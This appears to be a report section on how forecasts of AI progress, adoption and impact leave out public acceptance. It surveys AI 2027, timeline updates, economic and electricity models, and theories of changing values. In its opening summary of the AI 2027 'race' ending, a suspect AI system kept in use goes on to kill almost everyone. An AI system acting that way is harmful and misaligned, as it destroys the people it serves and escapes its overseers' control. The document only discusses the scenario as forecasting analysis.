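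In *AI 2027*, public anger about AI changes almost nothing until the leak. The White House knows that AI is unpopular, so it offers job training and unemployment insurance, but it keeps racing because it fears losing to China. After the leak, a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether OpenBrain should keep using the suspect system. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Most Americans later favour negotiating a pause with China, but the president refuses, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears.

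Two votes therefore separate the endings. The authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful path. They thought the public would most likely turn sharply against AI without changing the outcome.

That considered judgement about politics may be right, but the public in the scenario acts mainly by putting pressure on Washington. The scenario has AI needing 33 gigawatts of American power capacity in 2026, about 2.5 per cent of the total, yet no town refuses to host the data centres before the endings diverge. In reality, opponents of data centres won most of their 2026 victories in towns and counties.

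### The same group's 2026 forecasts

The AI Futures Project has since replaced the scenario's dates with estimates from a mathematical model, which it updates every few months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The authors explained the change with evidence about capability:

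- METR, an independent group that tests AI systems, had published a better version of its measure of how long a programming task AI can complete.
- New models had kept up the fast growth in that measure, and the authors now thought it doubled every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5.
- Kokotajlo had concluded that AI would need to handle tasks of about one year, rather than three, to reach the milestone.

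In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses uplift, which is programmers' speed with AI divided by their speed without it. The forecasters subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and extend the trend. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder is 0.5. One doubling raises the uplift to 2, and a second raises it to 3.

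The other method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. Revenue depends on customers, so it is the input that a loss of public acceptance would affect most directly. But extending a past revenue trend assumes that acceptance will not change.

The November update was a larger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was advancing AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the 2025 scenario. Earlier in the year, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

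All the authors now expect an AI to match the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This explicit condition holds public acceptance constant, so the forecast would not be wrong if voters or governments forced a slowdown. But the post's full title omits the condition and puts the "intelligence explosion" (the rapid acceleration once AI does AI research) in 2027 "after all".

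Turning a conditional forecast into an ordinary one takes a second number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 20 per cent chance of a slowdown that would push it past the end of the year. The overall chance is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.56

The AI Futures Project does take politics seriously. In January it invited readers to predict public opinion in 2026 alongside benchmark scores and revenues. In July, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), it published a plan to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to 2040 through a verified agreement between the United States, China and other powers. Kokotajlo acknowledged that policymakers would probably not listen. So the group forecasts a world without a slowdown while campaigning for one. That is consistent, but readers who want to know what will probably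 happen also need the group's estimate of its chance of success.

### Slow adoption as the normal case

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but slowly. They reject the idea that a technology determines its own course, and stress how long institutions take to adapt. At a World Bank conference, Narayanan, in a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divided the process into four stages and gave an example of each:

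| Stage | Example from AI |
|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots |
| Products and applications | A program that helps people write code |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person |

A capability forecast covers only the invention stage. Narayanan lists laws and norms among the limits on the speed of later stages, and expects AI's effects to unfold "over decades". O'Reilly, a technology publisher, summarises the argument as adoption moving at the pace of human behaviour rather than capability.

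Narayanan and Kapoor include public acceptance as one of several factors that slow adoption, but they do not estimate how large its effect is. Some past cases fit this description, such as hospitals that take years to trust a new device. But people can also withdraw acceptance suddenly after adoption has begun. Germany closed working reactors within weeks of Fukushima, and British supermarkets removed genetically modified soya within a year.

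In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project objects on other grounds, arguing that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and will become capable enough to make its critics' estimates of what it can't do irrelevant. The two sides disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and less about how the public will react. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that each worldview can seem almost true by definition to the people who hold it.

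Narayanan and Kapoor also found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in 2025, disappointed many people. Their argument is about adoption, so a weak model does not confirm it, nor do the rapid advances of 2026 refute it. A better test is how many employers change the way they work. The share of American workers who use AI in their jobs has risen only slowly since 2024, which fits their view better than it fits an explosion, but an explosion might not show up in that figure until it was well under way.

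### Models with no term for the public

Economists' models usually omit public acceptance. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, released a growth model called GATE in 2025. In GATE, more spending on computing lets AI perform more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing. This feedback can produce very fast growth. The model includes some frictions, such as the cost of increasing investment quickly, but it does not account for customers or voters refusing AI.

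GATE also has a single planner choose how much to invest on behalf of one representative household, a common practice in growth economics. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it leaves out disagreement between households, so the model can't represent some people voting against a data centre or insisting on seeing a human doctor.

The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a much lower estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than about 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. He started with an estimate that AI could affect 19.9 per cent of the work in the economy, by value, and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 per cent of that. Where companies did use AI, it would cut total costs by about 14.4 per cent:

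0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

The first section multiplied the potential market by the affordable share and the accepted share. In Acemoglu's estimate, the share of work that AI can affect corresponds to the potential market, and the profitable share corresponds to the affordable share. He leaves out the accepted share, which amounts to setting it to 1. If customers, regulators and professional bodies allowed only half of the profitable uses, the gain would fall to 0.33 per cent. His figure for the work that AI can affect predates today's systems and is probably too low. If that share has doubled, the increase would exactly offset a halving of the accepted share.

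Official electricity forecasts have the same gap. In December 2024 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which works for the US Department of Energy, estimated that American data centres had used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 and would use between 325 and 580 in 2028. Its researchers added up the power needed to run and cool the equipment they expected data centres to install. The range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would buy or how heavily they would use them.

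The Atomic Energy Commission's 1974 forecasts also left out public refusal. The laboratory's omission was reasonable at the time, because public opinion did not turn against data centres until more than a year later. Reusing the 2028 range now without adjusting it is assumption drag.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of several hundred AI experts for their estimates. In its first results, published in November 2025, the median expert expected workers to use generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024. Experts who expected a backlash could lower their estimates, so the panel may well have allowed for public resistance. But the median doesn't show how much each expert allowed for it, and the institute would have to ask everyone again to update the forecast after a change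 in public opinion.

| Forecast | What it predicts | Kind of forecast | Treatment of public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | AI surpasses humans in 2027 and kills almost everyone in 2030 | Capability and impact | Falls sharply, without effect |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The same until October 2027, then a slowdown | Capability and impact | Falls as sharply and changes the outcome |
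| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers, probably in 2027 | Capability | Constant, as a stated condition |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms society over decades | Adoption and impact | A brake of unstated strength |
| Epoch AI's GATE | Growth as AI takes over more tasks | Impact | Absent |
| Acemoglu | Productivity 0.66 per cent higher after ten years | Impact | Absent |
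| Berkeley laboratory | Data centres use 325–580 terawatt-hours in 2028 | Adoption | Absent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI assists 18 per cent of working hours in 2030 | Adoption | Left to each expert |

The forecasters who expect the most from AI and those who expect the least both use models that leave out public acceptance, so the omission is not a sign of optimism about the technology. An economist may leave it out because it is hard to measure, and a capability forecaster because it seems irrelevant.

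### Why the omission matters

Many uses of AI need someone's permission. A hospital that wanted to replace a radiologist with AI would need a law that lets a machine sign the report, an insurer willing to cover its mistakes, and patients who don't object. Any of these groups could still refuse even if the AI model improved. A company that gives its staff a chatbot to draft emails needs almost no permission. An adoption forecast that treats the two uses alike will probably be too high for the hospital even if it is right about the emails.

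Courts can also change adoption without any new law. An AI company that expects to pay for every serious mistake will charge more or withdraw from the riskiest uses. Meta similarly agreed to change its apps for teenagers after losing in court. Professional bodies write many of the rules about who may give legal or medical advice. They have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, so they may block uses of AI that the public would welcome. A forecaster who looks only at opinion polls would miss this resistance, just as national polls did not reveal the small number of objectors who could delay a reactor.

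Executives at several leading AI companies told Axios that they considered AI as inevitable as the internet and were surprised by negative opinions of it. The head of one company that makes an AI email assistant said, "We don't really see that." Analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley took public pushback more seriously, calling it an emerging "binding constraint", especially on data centres. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would let companies build more. The term may be premature, since grid connections also limit construction, but the analysts did treat public acceptance as something that can vary.

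The earlier cases give forecasters some reason to include public acceptance, but also reason not to expect too much of it. European opposition almost completely stopped farmers there from planting genetically modified crops. But slow demand and high costs explain most of the reactors that were forecast and never built, and Concorde sold badly even on routes where noise was no obstacle. An AI forecaster who added public acceptance but left out cost would repeat the common mistake of blaming the reactor and Concorde failures mainly on public opposition.

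### Why it may not matter much

Unlike those technologies, AI can be useful to a company that doesn't sell it. An AI system that nobody outside the company may use can still help design its successor, whereas a reactor is worthless without permission to run. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its strongest systems to itself, and most Americans learn about one of them only through a leak. METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at twice the historical rate also concerned work inside the company, which needs no consent from customers or neighbours.

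The company still needs electricity, sites and money from outside. Lawmakers can also regulate what happens inside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the government should be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models. Lifland (2026) agreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Companies can therefore advance without public consent only because lawmakers have not yet required that consent.

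Competition weakens the effect of any single refusal. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the public stopped one American company, a rival would reach the same point within months. If it stopped all of them, China could get there within about a year. Europe's refusal of modified crops also had a limited effect, reducing their area worldwide by at most 8 per cent.

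The comparison probably understates the effect of an American refusal, because American companies lead in AI, while Europe was never the main source of modified seed. Lifland and colleagues think China could steal the method for training an advanced model, and a follower that copies from the leader will slow down if the leader stops. Governments may also agree to stop together. In the race ending, China asks for a pause, and the AI Futures Project thinks a delay of several years in real life would require an international deal.

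People also use things they disapprove of. Students who wished TikTok didn't exist kept using it because their friends did, and a worker who dislikes AI may use it because colleagues do. For free or cheap chatbots, falling approval is therefore weak evidence that adoption will fall.

Under the shortest timelines, the public has little time to influence AI development. If AI matches the best AI researchers in 2027, it will do so before the next presidential election. Public opinion can change quickly, as the polls on data centres show, but laws usually take longer. Australia's age limit for social media took effect about a year after parliament passed it, and the EU's gene-editing rules will apply two years after they came into force. The German government could shut seven reactors within days because it already had authority over them. A government that wanted to stop an AI company that fast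 would need similar powers in advance.

Most people also don't expect AI to advance this quickly. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* Only 28.4 per cent thought AI would ever do all kinds of jobs as well as humans, and those who did tended to think it was more than 20 years away. People who think a danger is decades away have little reason to demand action now. The answers were not very firm, though, since more respondents (33.9 per cent) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected AI to match humans at all jobs. Swedes may also have shortened their estimates in the two years since the survey.

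Forecasters have also revised their dates substantially. Kokotajlo's median dates went from late 2029 to 2027 within a year, and they could move back. If the milestones slip into the 2030s, voters will have several elections to respond.

### What a delay costs

How much opposition matters depends on how fast AI is growing. Suppose that the computing capacity available for AI doubles every year, and that opposition removes a fixed share of what would otherwise exist at any date. The time needed to reach any given capacity then slips by:

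delay in years = log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share removed))

If opposition removes 20 per cent of capacity, it delays reaching the threshold by log₂(1.25) ≈ 0.32 years, or about four months. Removing half delays it by exactly one year, the time capacity takes to double, and removing 90 per cent delays it by only about 3.3 years. The delay is the same whether the threshold is twice today's capacity or a thousand times it.

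Opposition that lowers the growth rate has a much larger effect, because the delay increases with the distance to the threshold. The table compares these effects, and its last column shows capacity growing by 50 per cent a year instead of doubling.

| Capacity needed, as a multiple of today's | Years with no opposition | Years if 20% is removed | Years if 50% is removed | Years if growth falls to 50% a year |
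|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2.3 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.3 | 5 | 6.8 |
| 64 | 6 | 6.3 | 7 | 10.3 |

The same protests can either delay growth in capacity by a fixed amount or slow its rate. Suppose that towns refuse a fifth of all new data centres every year. If companies plan their building independently of what they already have, total capacity is about 20 per cent lower and the delay stays at about four months. If they use income from existing data centres to pay for new ones, each refusal also reduces what they can build later. Capacity then grows 1.8-fold a year instead of doubling, and reaching 16 times today's level takes 4.7 years, a delay of nearly nine months.

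A capability forecast depends on more than computing capacity. *AI 2027* attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms, which let developers get more from the same computers. If algorithms also double the effect of each computer every year, the combined total quadruples annually. Removing 20 per cent of the hardware then delays a threshold by less than two months:

log₄(1.25) ≈ 0.16 years

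The true delay would be somewhat longer, because researchers also need computers to test new algorithms. In the scenario, a shortage of computing for experiments slows even hundreds of thousands of AI researchers.

Estimates of voluntary delays show the same difference between a single setback and slower growth. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for their own AI research, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI).

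| Measure | Milestone | Median or modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | AI matches the best AI researchers | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | AI matches the best AI researchers | about 2 months |
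| 60–90-day wait | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week postponement has little effect because Anthropic's researchers keep working during it. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the resulting delay, but even a week's delay would be small. A waiting period applies to every new AI model, so its effects accumulate, and the 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 120 days. That is still far short of the years the AI Futures Project wants, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

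Both sets of estimates come from one model, so they are not independent evidence, and that model failed to predict the acceleration in 2026. The estimates also assume that the measures last and that companies obey them. But they suggest that public pressure would change a capability forecast by years if it led to a law or treaty that slowed every leading developer for as long as it was in force. Blocking one data centre or postponing one training run would hardly matter.

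### Capability, adoption and impact

Assuming that public acceptance won't change usually causes only a small error in capability forecasts for the next two or three years. Even a large loss of data centres would shift the dates by months, less than the uncertainty about the technology. A deliberate slowdown by governments is the exception. Like the vote on Austria's finished reactor, it can't sensibly be averaged into a single forecast. Forecasters should publish one date that assumes no slowdown, as Lifland and colleagues did, along with the probability of a slowdown and a date that assumes one.

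Assuming that public acceptance stays constant distorts adoption forecasts most where a few people can refuse on behalf of everyone, as with data centre sites and licensed professions, and least for chatbots that people can use privately. An average for the whole economy, such as the share of working hours AI is expected to affect, can look accurate because errors for hospitals, schools and offices cancel out. Forecasters could publish a separate estimate of acceptance for each field, which others could update when opinion changed.

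Impact forecasts inherit errors from forecasts of both capability and adoption. The growth GATE predicts depends on companies using AI wherever it works, so a loss of public acceptance that only slightly delays the technology could still greatly reduce its effect on output. Impact forecasts can also be too low, since governments eager for cures may approve medical AI faster than forecasters expect. Forecasts of catastrophe also need to account for changes in public values. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same technology until October 2027, so the probability of disaster depends heavily on the probability that public pressure changes the oversight committee's vote on whether to slow down. *AI 2027* gives no number for that.

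## Whether changes in public values can be forecast

To estimate the chance that public pressure will change such a vote, a forecaster would need a way to predict what people will care about. American philosophers and social scientists tried to develop one in the 1960s. We can now check some of their forecasts for 2000, along with a theory of changing values that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart published in 1971. Inglehart did much better, but he predicted slow change between generations, which explains few of the sudden losses of acceptance in the earlier cases.

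### American values in 2000, forecast in the 1960s

Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh and a consultant to RAND, argued in *The Future as an Object of Research* (1967) that technology forecasters need to predict changes in people's values. Progress gives people opportunities, he wrote, but their values determine whether they take them. He called the tools for predicting changes in values "sadly lacking".

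Rescher and another philosopher, Kurt Baier, had already led a project in Pittsburgh to develop such tools, with money from IBM and the Carnegie Corporation. They published the results in 1969 as *Values and the Future*. A review in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, also titled *Values and the Future*, describes their main experiment. Two teams decided how to spend money on speeding up 20 technologies thought likely by 2000, including household robots, weather control, fusion power and banks of eggs and sperm. One team had to maximise national output and the other had to enhance human freedom, but their choices were surprisingly similar.

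Other players judged the results while pretending to live in the year 2000. Those who played teenagers, the poor or the elderly favored the freer world more than those who played housewives or middle-class workers did.

The reviewer blamed the teams' similar choices on the shared outlook of the players, who came from places such as IBM, RAND and the National Science Foundation. Any forecaster who asks experts to imagine future values has this problem. An engineer who plays a teenager of 2000 can only draw on what engineers thought of teenagers in 1966. Other lists from the period may also reflect the outlook of the people who made them. Rescher (1967) noted in *Value-Considerations in Public Policy Issues of the Year 2000* that a list by a commission of American scholars emphasised social values and ability, and left out traditional virtues of character.

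Rescher also used a questionnaire to forecast which American values would become more or less important by 2000. Most of his categories, such as "the civic virtues", are too broad to score for accuracy. The table below shows some of the book's clearer forecasts.

| Forecast in *Values and the Future* | What happened |
|---|---|
| Social accountability gains weight | Too vague to score |
| Personal liberty loses weight | Mostly wrong about private life. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11% in 1973 to more than a quarter in 2000 |
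| Property rights lose weight | Doubtful. After the Supreme Court let a city take private homes for redevelopment in 2005, more than 40 states tightened their laws |
| Governments and companies come to depend on "value-impact forecasters" | Wrong. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came closest, and Congress closed it in 1995 |

The last forecast came from the writer Alvin Toffler, who wrote the book's introduction. The forecasts of technology had mixed results too. Sperm banks were common by 2000, but nobody could control the weather or run a fusion power station. The contributors were asking how these technologies would affect values, so some of their forecasts about values assumed technologies that never arrived.

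### Inglehart's theory

Inglehart (1971), in *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, argued that people who have always had enough money and safety will give more weight to other things, such as free expression. He compared them to a man lost in a desert, who thinks of little but water until he finds some and then starts to worry about food. He later called this idea the scarcity hypothesis.

He combined it with a socialisation hypothesis, that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. Someone who grew up hungry in the 1930s would still put economic security first in the prosperous 1960s. A country's priorities would therefore change mainly as younger cohorts replaced older ones, a generation after its living conditions changed.

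To test this, pollsters interviewed about 10,400 people in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands in early 1970. They asked each person to choose the two most desirable of four goals:

- maintaining order in the nation
- giving people more say in important political decisions
- fighting rising prices
- protecting freedom of speech

Inglehart called people who chose order and fighting rising prices "acquisitive", and those who chose political say and free speech "post-bourgeois". He later renamed the groups "materialist" and "post-materialist". Materialists outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to one among people aged 65 or over, while post-materialists were slightly ahead among those under 25.

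A single survey can't show whether young people would keep these views or become more materialist with age. Inglehart predicted they would keep them, and that the number of post-materialists would grow if prosperity continued. He checked these predictions against 35 years of surveys in *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (2008).

| Prediction | Record up to 2006 |
|---|---|
| Each generation keeps its priorities as it ages | Correct. Most generations were slightly more post-materialist at the end than at the start |
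| Post-materialists catch up as older generations die | Correct. In Western Europe, materialists had been four times as numerous in the early 1970s, but post-materialists were slightly ahead by 2006 |
| The change depends on growing security | Consistent. Europeans born after 1965 grew up with high unemployment and welfare cuts, and were no more post-materialist than those born just before them |

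Few social science forecasts from 1971 have held up as well as Inglehart's. His forecast was also useful because he said what would have to continue for it to come true. By 2008 he expected the shift in values in Western Europe to end within about two decades unless people's sense of security began rising again.

### What critics dispute

Inglehart assessed his own predictions, and other political scientists have questioned his four-item test. In 1991 Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out that it includes rising prices but not unemployment. Someone who fears losing a job but isn't worried about inflation has no item that covers that fear, and may pick free speech instead and so count as less materialist. Inflation fell in much of Europe during the 1980s while unemployment stayed high, so some of the recorded change may have come from the choice of items. Inglehart later controlled for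 both inflation and unemployment and still found a trend towards post-materialism in all eight West European countries with two decades of data.

Scott Flanagan objected that the test mixes worry about money with belief in authority, since a person may want order because of the second and not the first. The labels also leave out many people, since only about half of those interviewed in 1970 chose one of the two matching pairs.

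Education could also explain the gap between generations. In the Netherlands, 87 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 in 1970 had gone beyond primary school, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 65 or over. If schooling rather than security made the young post-materialist, the forecast for 1970 to 2006 would have been about the same, because better-educated generations would still have replaced less-educated ones. The two explanations would lead to different forecasts for a country that expanded its schools during a long recession.

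A bigger problem for a technology forecaster is that people's general priorities are a poor guide to what will happen to particular technologies. By 2006 post-materialists outnumbered materialists by five to one in Sweden, but the country still had ten working reactors that Swedes had voted to phase out. Inglehart's theory is also more useful for countries that are still growing richer, which may follow the path of those that are already rich, than for the richest countries, which have no such path to follow.

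### The speed of cohort replacement

Suppose that cohort replacement renews 2 per cent of a country's adult population each year. If the newcomers are 30 points more likely to hold some view than the people they replace, and nobody else changes their mind, the national average moves by:

0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points a year

Inglehart's surveys give a similar rate. In 1970, on average across his six countries, about 36 per cent of people were materialist and 12 per cent post-materialist. This 24-point gap had closed by 2006, so it shrank by about 0.7 points a year.

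Generational replacement moves the average by 0.6 points a year, so an 18-point change takes 30 years. Opposition to local data centres rose by 33 points in one year. Replacement can't explain that at any speed, because replacing every adult in the country would move the average by only 30 points. Between February and May 2026, opposition rose by 20 points, while three months of replacement would have moved it by 0.15 points. American support for nuclear energy fell from 62 per cent to less than half between 2010 and 2016, when replacement would have moved it by less than 4 points.

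A swing of tens of points within months must therefore come from people changing their minds, or from a change in who was asked or how. News, prices, campaigns and party loyalties can all change people's minds, and can change them back a year later. But a change from generational replacement usually lasts until the next generation holds different views.

Some lasting changes in values have also been too fast for generational replacement to explain. The share of Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations rose from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021, or about 1.1 points a year. Replacement alone could have produced that rise only if newcomers had been over 50 points more accepting than the people they replaced throughout those 48 years. Many Americans must have changed their minds as adults, which is the exception under Inglehart's socialisation hypothesis.

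### Philosophers who don't predict

Philosophers of technology have recently returned to the subject, with a different aim. Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina, writing in 2022, distinguished three kinds of change that a new technology can bring about:

- Value dynamism: people work out what their existing values require in a new situation, and the values stay as they were.
- Value adaptation: an existing value proves inadequate, and people revise what it means.
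- Value emergence: people develop a new value because their old ones don't cover the problem. Sustainability is a common example.

Most of the earlier cases look like value dynamism, which in this report's terms is a change in attitudes or priorities rather than values. For example, Europeans who had already refused hormone-treated beef applied the same standards to genetically modified maize. The EU's precautionary principle is closer to value adaptation, because lawmakers changed what they meant by "safe enough" after BSE.

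Van de Poel and Kudina draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people revise their values when they face a situation that their usual judgements can't settle. If Dewey was right, even better data won't let forecasters predict every change in values, because people will form some future values in response to experiences that nobody has had yet.

In 2021 the legal philosopher John Danaher proposed "axiological futurism", the systematic study of how values may change. He wanted to map the values people could come to hold and look for what makes those values change. For example, he considered how values might differ depending on whether a society relies mainly on individual, collective or artificial intelligence to solve its problems.

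That range is enormous, so Jeroen Hopster argued in 2022 that the work should concentrate on "realistic possibilities". Historical knowledge helps identify them, because a change that resembles earlier ones is more plausible than one without precedent. Hopster also advised paying particular attention to possible changes that carry serious moral risks, even if they aren't the most likely.

The Dutch researchers Tsjalling Swierstra, Marianne Boenink and Dirk Stemerding had already been writing "techno-moral scenarios", in which a technology and people's morals change each other. They begin with current moral views and how these developed, then imagine the new technology arriving, the arguments for and against it, and how people might settle them, before moving to the next stage. Someone using this method for IVF in 1971 could have started with married couples, imagined that routine success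 would lead single women to ask for treatment, and so anticipated a dispute that France settled only in 2021.

Most of this work avoids saying which future is likely, partly because public predictions can change what they predict. Rescher gave the example of election forecasts, which may win votes for the expected winner or for the rival. Another reason is that philosophers write scenarios to help people decide what they want, and a prediction might make one outcome seem settled. Iklé (1971), in *Social Forecasting and the Problem of Changing Values*, similarly wrote that government planners often presented a single forecast as inevitable to hide their wish to impose their own preferences on the next generation.

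These are good reasons for scholars not to predict, but a company planning a factory still has to assume something about the public. Scenarios also can't turn out wrong, as Inglehart's forecast could have, so it is hard to learn which scenario writers are good.

### Testing language models on survey trends

Max Ghenis wants predictions that researchers can score. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (2026), he tested language models on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions since 1972. He gave a model the past results for a question, told it to act as a social scientist at an earlier date, and asked it to predict the result at a later date. To keep the test fair, he used models whose training data ended before the survey they had to predict.

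Ghenis also reports his results in a book chapter, *Simulating Values*, but with different numbers, so the table lists the versions separately. The errors are average distances from the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | Preprint, 14-year test | Preprint, 3-year test | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Forecast | 2024, from data up to 2010 | 2024, from data up to 2021 | 2024, from data up to 2021 |
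| Questions | 16 | 2 | 17 |
| Model's average error | 6.4 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
| Assuming no change | 9.2 | not given | not given |
| Extending a straight line | not given | not given | 7.2 |
| Average of all past results | not given | not given | 10.6 |

In the 14-year test, the model did better than assuming no change, and it got the direction of change right on at least 14 of the 16 questions. It correctly predicted that trust in other people would fall. But its training data ran to September 2021 and may have covered most of the trends it was asked to predict, so the test is closer to a three-year forecast than a 14-year one.

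Both versions describe the language models as 2.2 times better than simpler methods. In the chapter, that figure holds only against the average of all past results, which is a weak baseline when opinion has been moving in one direction for decades. The error from extending a straight line was 1.5 times GPT-4o's (7.2 versus 4.8). GPT-4o's forecasts are still a real improvement, if the result holds up in later surveys.

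GPT-4o's worst forecast was on same-sex relations. In the preprint, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with them rose to 62 per cent in 2021. The model predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a range of 66 to 72, but the true figure was 54.7. Its error of 14 points was about twice the error from assuming no change. The chapter describes a much bigger drop, from 72 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent, while the preprint gives 61 per cent for 2022. The preprint's figure fits better with its breakdown by party, in which only Democrats were above 70 per cent in 2021.

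Cohort replacement can't have caused the reversal, because acceptance fell within every age group:

| Age | 2021 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 79 | 69 |
| 30–44 | 68 | 61 |
| 45–64 | 61 | 51 |
| 65 and over | 53 | 45 |

Ghenis suggests a political backlash, but also warns that the survey had moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires, where people may answer sensitive questions more frankly. This change in method can't easily explain the 6-point fall between 2022 and 2024, since the preprint describes both surveys as mostly online. Support for legal abortion for any reason, by contrast, rose from 56 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2024, so a forecaster couldn't have got both questions right by assuming a general conservative or liberal trend.

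The models' ranges were also too narrow. In the preprint's test of 17 questions, the 80 per cent ranges contained the true answer only 59 per cent of the time. Ghenis widened them by 21 per cent and then made forecasts as far ahead as 2100. The forecast for same-sex relations in 2030 was 66 per cent, with a range of 57 to 75, but the 2024 result was already below that range. He thinks the recent fall is probably noise in a long upward trend. He may be right, but anyone who assumed the trend would continue would at first treat a lasting reversal as noise too.

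In a related project with an easier task, Kim and Lee (2023, *AI-Augmented Surveys*) trained language models on 3,110 opinions from 68,846 participants in the General Social Survey to estimate answers the survey had never collected. The models did well at filling gaps between years when the survey had asked a question, but much worse on questions they had never seen. New technologies raise questions of the second kind, since surveys in 1960 did not ask about sonic booms over Oklahoma City and surveys in 2015 did not ask about AI data centres.

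Ghenis hopes such forecasts could eventually help decide which values AI systems should follow, by estimating what people would want after long reflection. He accepts that predicting a value doesn't justify it, and wants the public to have a say in how anyone uses the forecasts. Iklé's complaint about planners would apply fairly strongly to an AI company that ignored either point.

### What a forecaster can do now

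Iklé thought that any forecast reaching more than three to five years ahead had to consider changes in values, and he offered a way to plan without knowing what those changes will be. He used abortion law as his example. In Hungary, births fell from an average of 21 per 1,000 people in the five years before legalisation in 1956 to 15 in the five years after. A planner deciding how many schools to build may not be able to predict such a law, but can make one plan for a country with legal abortion and another for a country without it.

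His three-to-five-year threshold is reasonable for values but too long for attitudes and priorities, as the rapid swing against data centres shows. His example also shows why forecasters should treat laws and public opinion separately. The US Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973, then let states ban it again in 2022 even though public support for it was rising.

Suppose a forecaster is estimating how many parcels drones will deliver in 2032. The forecaster thinks that drones could carry 1,000 million parcels a year and will be cheap enough for 30 per cent of them. The forecaster also writes down a figure for public acceptance, then changes it and names the event that would cause the change.

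| Assumption about the public | Accepted and permitted share | Parcels in 2032 (millions) | Event to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns go on allowing flights as they do today | 0.8 | 240 | None |
| Large cities restrict flights because of noise | 0.5 | 150 | A big city passes the first limit |
| The government bans flights over houses | 0.1 | 30 | A drone kills someone on the ground |

Anyone who disagrees with the forecast can now see whether they disagree about the drones or about how people will respond to them. When a city passes a noise limit, the forecaster can update one number instead of redoing the whole forecast.

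The company using the forecast may not need a precise probability for a ban. Suppose it can build ten depots, which would earn $60 million if flights stay legal and lose $80 million if the government bans them over houses. Three depots would earn $30 million or $10 million. If *p* is the chance of a ban, the expected profits are equal when:

60 − 140*p* = 30 − 20*p*, so *p* = 0.25

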